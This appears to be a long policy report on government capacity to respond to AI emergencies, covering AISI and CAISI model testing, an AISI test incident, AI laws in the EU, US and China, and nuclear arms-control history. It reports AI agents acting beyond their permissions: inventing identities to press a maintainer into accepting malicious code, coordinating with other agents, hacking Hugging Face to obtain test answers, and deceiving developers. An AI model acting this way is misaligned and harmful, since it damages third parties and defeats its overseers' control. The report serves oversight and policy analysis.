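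AISI also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

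AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once given access. It couldn't say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones, because the simulated networks had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This finding was more useful than a verdict that the model was dangerous, because it helped organisations decide which systems to worry about first.

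The finding was soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in mid-May, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. A government that had started building a testing body in April would have been recruiting while the model was improving. It would also have had no earlier results for comparison, although it could have tested any older models that were still available.

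British officials used the April results mainly to give advice. AISI told organisations to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep proper logs, and it published a joint article with the NCSC on how defenders could use AI. In October the government announced a larger package in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the package included planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Several serious AI incidents had happened by then, so it is hard to know how much the Mythos tests contributed to the package.

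In the United States, NIST's list of CAISI reports includes no assessment of Mythos. CAISI may have tested the model privately, but it seems to have had little say in what happened next. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* names seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions. They included the national cyber director and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. But when a dispute arose over access to Anthropic's models, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access.

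Amazon also took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, although he doesn't oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A company with an urgent worry will go to whoever it thinks can act on it, and in 2026 that was evidently not the government's AI testing centre.

Mythos acted as a focusing event in Washington. Fortune describes the administration embracing oversight policies it had previously rejected. CAISI signed its three new access agreements less than a month after the announcement. This was probably easier because it had used similar agreements since 2024. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

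### When a test goes wrong

In late July 2026, three months after the Mythos tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

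AISI was partly responsible. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice in such tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI had accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered them quickly enough as models improved.

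The incident is a mild example of the loss of control that Somani and colleagues worry about. Their report, published by the research organisation RAND, divides the response to such an event into detection, escalation and containment.

- **Detection:** They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and which signs to look for. They also want better tests and some tracking of large computing resources.
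- **Escalation:** Developers should decide in advance whom to alert and rehearse doing it. Governments should consider making companies report incidents, and should protect employees who raise the alarm.
- **Containment:** Developers should prepare fast and flexible ways of stopping a model. These may fail if the model has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

AISI was slow to detect the agents' unauthorised activity, which began on 25 July. Nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when a general security system picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system to watch the agents as they worked. It escalated the problem more quickly. The team running the test began reviewing the activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI quickly declared an incident, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

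Containment took about an hour. AISI owned the test, so it could stop every run and isolate the machines. If the same agents had been running in a company's data centre, AISI would have had to ask the company to do it. Containment was also easier because none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI has since been adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

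Opponents of government testing could reasonably point out that the testers created this danger themselves, and that a testing body adds one more place where something can go wrong. But companies run dangerous tests too, and AISI published enough detail for them to avoid the same mistakes.

### Three capacities

Five months before Mythos, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), which describes three connected capacities the US government needed. Situational awareness means knowing what AI can do and what risks are emerging. Policy agility means being able to change rules quickly when the risks change. Incident response means limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

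To improve situational awareness, CNAS wanted the government to fund CAISI properly and make it the lead agency on AI risks. To help policy adapt quickly, it proposed a national security working group that would plan for particular scenarios and report regularly to Congress. Its proposals for incident response included regular exercises with companies, a review after every major incident, and talks with other countries, including hostile ones, about handling incidents as they happen.

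A year later, CAISI had wider access to models but neither the money nor the authority that CNAS had recommended. Britain was stronger on situational awareness, and AISI's work with the NCSC had given it an early form of incident response. But Britain had shown little policy agility, since years of test results had not yet led to any power to obtain or stop a model.

CNAS argued to people who want AI to advance quickly that a disaster could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. This is a good reason to prevent disasters but a weaker argument for building a capable agency, because having a specialised nuclear regulator did not spare the United States a backlash after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

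### Access, independence and power

Both testing bodies depend on companies agreeing to share their models. CNAS expects voluntary access to work less well as companies have more to lose by being open, and suggests that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case it fails. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's access has already been under threat.

A legal right of access would help, though perhaps less than its supporters expect. The main developers are American, and a company that disliked a British demand could release its model in Britain late or not at all. Some of AISI's access also depends on trust. Developers switch off safeguards for it and let it attack the systems they use to monitor their own AI, but they might do only the legal minimum if AISI became a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate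 path" as calls for regulation grow. To avoid this problem, the government could keep AISI as a research body and give the legal power to another body, which would use it only if a company refused to cooperate.

Dependence on the companies could also make the testers too friendly to them. People move between the companies and the testing bodies. AISI recruited some of its first leaders from Google DeepMind, and the first director of the American institute later joined Anthropic. The testing bodies would find such moves hard to avoid without hiring people who know less about frontier models.

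AISI's publications give some evidence that AI companies haven't captured it. It named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its incident report. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. It has also published a method for breaking the safeguards of the best-defended models. A company would not have wanted these findings made public, though outsiders can't know what AISI chose to leave out.

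Political pressure is the more obvious problem in the United States. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This gives CAISI a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous American model, since foreign regulators would also read any report it published.

The lack of power to act is harder to fix. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview before AISI published anything. If Anthropic had released the model generally, AISI could only have warned people. The Commons committee's list of what is missing includes a power to stop dangerous AI and stronger safeguards before a developer does something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

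A British law would not have been much use against Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The company planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published about a week after the release, reported that it was behind the leading American models at hacking. If they had found it was ahead, they would have had a few days to warn people and no way to make Moonshot delay publishing the weights.

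## AI laws and emergency powers in the European Union, the United States and China

If AISI and CAISI had found Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish, they would have needed a law to stop Moonshot. The four legal powers that matter most in an AI emergency are the powers to make a developer hand over information, protect employees who report a danger, update the definition of which models the law covers, and order a developer to stop or fix something. The European Union now has all four, at least on paper. California and New York have concentrated on information, and the US federal government relies mainly on promises.

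### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal regulated AI by what people used it for, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models. The act became law in 2024. Developers had to follow the new chapter from August 2025, a year before the Commission could penalize violations.

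The EU AI Office can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports a reckless release in Europe is probably reporting a breach of the law, which may not be true elsewhere.

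The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without new legislation, unless the Parliament or national governments object. It can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

The rules for "high-risk" uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, have been delayed. Companies were supposed to comply by August 2026, but the technical standards they needed were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They left the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, the National Law Review notes, and gave the AI Office more power.

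So the part of the act the Commission had planned from the start was late, while the part legislators improvised halfway through arrived on time. This is some evidence for improvising, but legislators could add the new chapter within about a year only because they already had a bill to add it to.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets large AI developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to publish and follow those practices. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma between acting too early and too late by producing evidence for better laws.

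According to Brookings, the law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the office the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. The office runs a confidential channel for both kinds of report.

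Much depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

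Three of the four require that someone has already been harmed. This makes the law less useful for early warning, because officials would most like to hear about near misses.

The protection for employees is narrow too. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited it to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general employment law.

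Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, though employees covered by its whistleblower rules can sue. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The company published its first framework voluntarily in 2023, but SB 53 now legally requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

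New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

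New York kept a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Unlike its Californian counterpart, this office can write rules, so it can fill in details without going back to the legislature. According to Davis Polk, it can also accept federal reporting standards in place of its own, which would spare companies duplicate reports if Congress passed a law. Illinois has a similar statute, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

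None of these state laws gives an official the power to switch off a model.

### When a definition goes out of date

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was tougher. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over the bill.

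The bill would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had apparently cost far less than $100 million to train.

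It is tempting to conclude that legislators should have counted computing operations and left money out of it. But that wouldn't have caught R1 either. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's base model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

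6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's further training added relatively little. Any fixed number will miss a developer that finds a cheaper method, so it matters how quickly the number can be corrected. The Commission could have added R1 to its list based on the model's abilities. SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations. California's technology department can advise the legislature to change the definition, but legislators still have to pass a bill.

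SB 53 also imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the law would not apply to a small company with a dangerous model.

### Promises in Washington

The US federal government nearly adopted a reporting rule for AI developers. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to demand information from companies training the largest models. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule that would have required developers to report every three months on their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

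The rule would not have helped much in the first hours of an emergency, because the reports were quarterly. But officials would have known which companies were training what, and whom to call. Biden's order took much less time to produce than the EU's act, and his successor revoked it in a day. A statute would have been harder to repeal, though it would have taken longer to pass.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding", but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution"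 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and let the companies police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies accepted some on 3 December. Each company is due to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a date breaks no law, but if the companies keep to these dates, the accord will have produced internal standards in four months, far faster than any of the statutes.

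The administration has sometimes spoken as if it did have legal powers. In early October, Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing, 19 of them in August and one in May. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the task force's statement gave no penalty for failing to report. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

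The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

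David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and if every company has to wait, the leader keeps its lead. But the power to block training would most affect the companies closest to the frontier, including Anthropic. Whether the plan amounts to capture would depend largely on who wrote the thresholds and whether smaller companies were exempt. Even if Sacks is right, a government may still need the power to stop a training run.

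### China's emergency plan

China's national emergency plan of February 2025, which includes AI, has four phases:

1. **Prevention:** officials look for risks and try to reduce them.
2. **Monitoring and warning:** they watch for signs of trouble and issue graded alerts.
3. **Response and rescue:** they take charge of the event and limit the harm.
4. **Recovery:** they restore services, help the people affected and investigate what happened.

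The plan also sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, which determine how senior the officials in charge should be. This settles in advance who should take part in decisions, a question that Washington left open when Mythos appeared. But the plan covers everything from floods to riots, and little of it deals with AI in particular.

Chinese regulators can already make companies register public AI services before launch and can order a service to suspend operations. Separate rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours.

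The weak point in China's system is probably the reporting of bad news, since a one-hour deadline achieves little if people are afraid to report. China wrote its first general emergency plan after SARS and published it in 2006. Yet in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19.

### A serious incident, hour by hour

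Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, a large developer discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital group's computers and made patient records unavailable. The agent runs on a model already on sale. At 15:00 the developer learns that a patient has died because doctors couldn't see their records, and that others are still in danger. To compare the regimes, we assume the same events happen in each place and ignore time zones.

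| Place | Who must tell whom | Deadline | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Developer tells the Super Intelligence Force | "Immediately", with no stated penalty | Nothing under an AI statute |
| China | Hospital tells its regulator and the police, or the provincial internet regulator | Monday 10:00 if it is critical infrastructure, otherwise 13:00 | Suspension of a public AI service |
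| California, urgent notice | Developer tells the police or another suitable authority | Tuesday 15:00 | Nothing under SB 53 |
| European Union | Developer tells the AI Office | Wednesday 09:00 at the earliest | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| New York | Developer tells the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 15:00 | No shutdown; the state can seek penalties |
| California, full report | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 19 January | No shutdown; the state can seek penalties |

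The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that most of the leading developers have signed. The code allows two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach and ten for a death. A developer's lawyers might need time to work out which deadline applies.

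For the first six hours, the developer would probably have no legal obligations to California or New York, because nobody had been hurt. Only China sets a legal deadline on the first day, and it applies to the hospital, which may not know that an AI agent is responsible. The EU has the strongest powers over the developer, but the Commission is unlikely to order a recall by Wednesday because it would first need to establish what had happened.

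In practice, stopping the agent would be up to its developer. If the developer refused, or thought the agent harmless, American officials would have to persuade it, go to court or try to apply a law written for another purpose. A narrow power to order a temporary shutdown, subject to quick review by a judge, would fill this gap, but none of the American laws described here contains one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

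A real incident in July 2026 was harder for the law to deal with, because nobody died and the models were supposed to be taking a test. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said someone had broken into its systems. The attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models, including one it had not yet released, were responsible. They had apparently been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

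California learned little about the attack through its new law, SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, thinks it is "far from clear" whether the three state laws would require a report. The strongest argument for requiring one is that the models had deceived their developer, but someone would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

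SB 1047 might have done better, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says California should have chosen the original. But a report within 72 hours would not have stopped an attack that lasted hours, and OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway. The main benefit would have been that the government didn't have to depend on the company's willingness to disclose it.

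The attack changed minds. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He could do this quickly because the bill had set out the ideas two years earlier.

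The Commission's enforcement powers took effect 17 days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

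By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI about the attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The AI Office has the legal power to require more information in such cases, while California officials unsatisfied with OpenAI's account could only request it.

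However, the EU's position may be weaker than it looks. The AI Act, whose drafters were thinking mainly of products, generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as questioning the two companies in late November.

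Of these governments, the EU is still the best example of the value of starting early. If the Commission had begun drafting in July 2026 and taken as long as it did the first time, it would have gained its powers in late 2031. It might have moved faster after a shock, but the AI Office would still have had nothing to enforce in autumn 2026.

### A broad power used against Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the strongest legal action the US government took against an AI company that year. The designation followed a dispute over the use of Claude rather than an accident. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Congress had created the powers to make such designations to keep out suppliers that an adversary might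 use to sabotage government systems.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

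The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Almost any company that maintains and updates an AI model has that ability, so by this reasoning the government could designate nearly all of them. Officials would also want a developer to have that ability in an emergency, when they might need the developer to change a model or switch it off.

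Winter and Bullock left emergency powers out of their programme partly because of this case. The case is a good argument against vague powers but a weaker one against narrow powers. The Pentagon had turned to laws written for another purpose, and a government with no suitable law may do the same in a real emergency. A statute could limit a shutdown order to a stated danger, make the order expire within days and let the company appeal immediately. Under such a statute, Anthropic could have won its case by showing that its model did not pose the stated danger.

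Broad powers can also make companies more reluctant to share information. Anthropic voluntarily told the government about the visa applications two weeks after losing in the appeals court, while the government was still treating it as a security risk. Another company in that position might have consulted its lawyers before sharing the information.

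## The control of nuclear weapons after 1945

Controlling a foreign model such as Kimi K3 would take an international agreement. Governments have sought such agreements on nuclear weapons since 1946. Their most ambitious plan failed within a year, and the more modest system they have now took more than two decades to negotiate.

### The plan of 1946

Some scientists wanted to start work on international control before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and begin talks on control. After meeting Roosevelt, Bohr thought he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James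 Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The US government took up the idea after the war. In January 1946 it set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. They finished in March.

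The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, as they explained in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Atomic Archive reproduces. They concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while each country ran its own nuclear industry. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended to do with a legal plant. The consultants had even less faith in a simple promise not to use the bomb.

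The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under licence. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because nobody else could lawfully operate a dangerous plant. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed. It would also do research, since the consultants thought that inspectors who never worked with the technology would not know enough to protect anyone. The plan relied partly on "denaturing" fuel so that it could not be used in a bomb, which turned out to be technically impossible.

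President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to add penalties for countries that broke the rules. The permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto these penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan*), he warned that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

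Acheson and others thought the veto was a distraction, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the UN's rules. But Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

### Who would disarm first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. The two governments disagreed most about the order in which things should happen.

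| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium everywhere | Every country bans atomic weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | Once the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violations | The international system, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Stays in place |

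The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its facilities while the United States went on making bombs. If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still have the plants and the weapons. Lilienthal's consultants had used this point to reassure American readers in their chapter on the transition. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

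Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the American position to a card game. He said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Soviet position softened a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In a later UN debate, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time. The United States made no concessions on the main parts of its plan, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

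On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could still block the proposals in the Security Council.

### Whether agreement was possible

Some historians blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its terms. The Soviet Union had good reason to see the plan as a way to prolong the American monopoly, and one historian thinks Baruch designed it as propaganda. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any terms. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died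 in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan had enough separate problems to fail even without some of them. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. The American and Soviet governments were also quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Above all, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. This last argument is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone's personality. The evidence about Soviet thinking is thinner. Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister show that they followed the talks carefully, but not that either man wanted them to succeed.

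Hiroshima was a far greater focusing event than any AI incident so far, and the United States had a detailed plan for international control ready within seven months, but no agreement followed. A better plan would probably have failed too, because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so they had very different things to lose.

### An agency with little to inspect

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something smaller, an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the United States and the Soviet Union and share it out for peaceful use. Eighty-one countries approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). No nuclear crisis forced them to agree, although Cold War rivalry gave both sides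 a reason to take part.

The International Atomic Energy Agency was almost useless at first. David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft its statute and then worked there for 25 years, recalled in *Looking back* that in 1957 none of its four planned tasks was likely to begin soon. Nuclear material was plentiful, so nobody needed the agency to supply it. The agency also had no safeguards, the checks meant to ensure that countries do not turn civilian material into weapons.

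The International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the first safeguards agreement in January 1959, for one small Japanese reactor. The Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping poor countries, and India and others also distrusted them. The first general system, adopted in 1961, was weak because inspectors had to give a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government chose their route and could send officials with them everywhere.

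In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) attributes this to better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China and, above all, worry about West Germany's nuclear industry. By 1968 the International Atomic Energy Agency had rules for almost every type of nuclear plant. Governments negotiating a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons could therefore build on a system inspectors had already tested. If they had started from nothing in 1965, they would probably have had to postpone inspections or accept a treaty without them.

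The IAEA's history is one of the better arguments for building an institution before anyone is ready to use it fully. In 1960 a sceptic could fairly have called the agency a waste of money. It became valuable because it already existed when Soviet policy changed, which nobody had planned. Governments later gave it other work, including the nuclear accident conventions of 1986.

### What the missile crisis changed

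In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington and, with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The last round of talks, in Moscow in July 1963, took less than two weeks.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, and that speed depended on earlier work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, under pressure from a public frightened of radioactive fallout. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all except those underground. The crisis made leaders willing to sign a treaty, and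 the narrower draft became its basis.

Despite their fear of nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the hardest question, how to check for underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can detect from far away, but in 1963 a small underground test could be hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. In 1996 governments agreed on a treaty banning all tests, but it has never entered into force.

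### The Non-Proliferation Treaty
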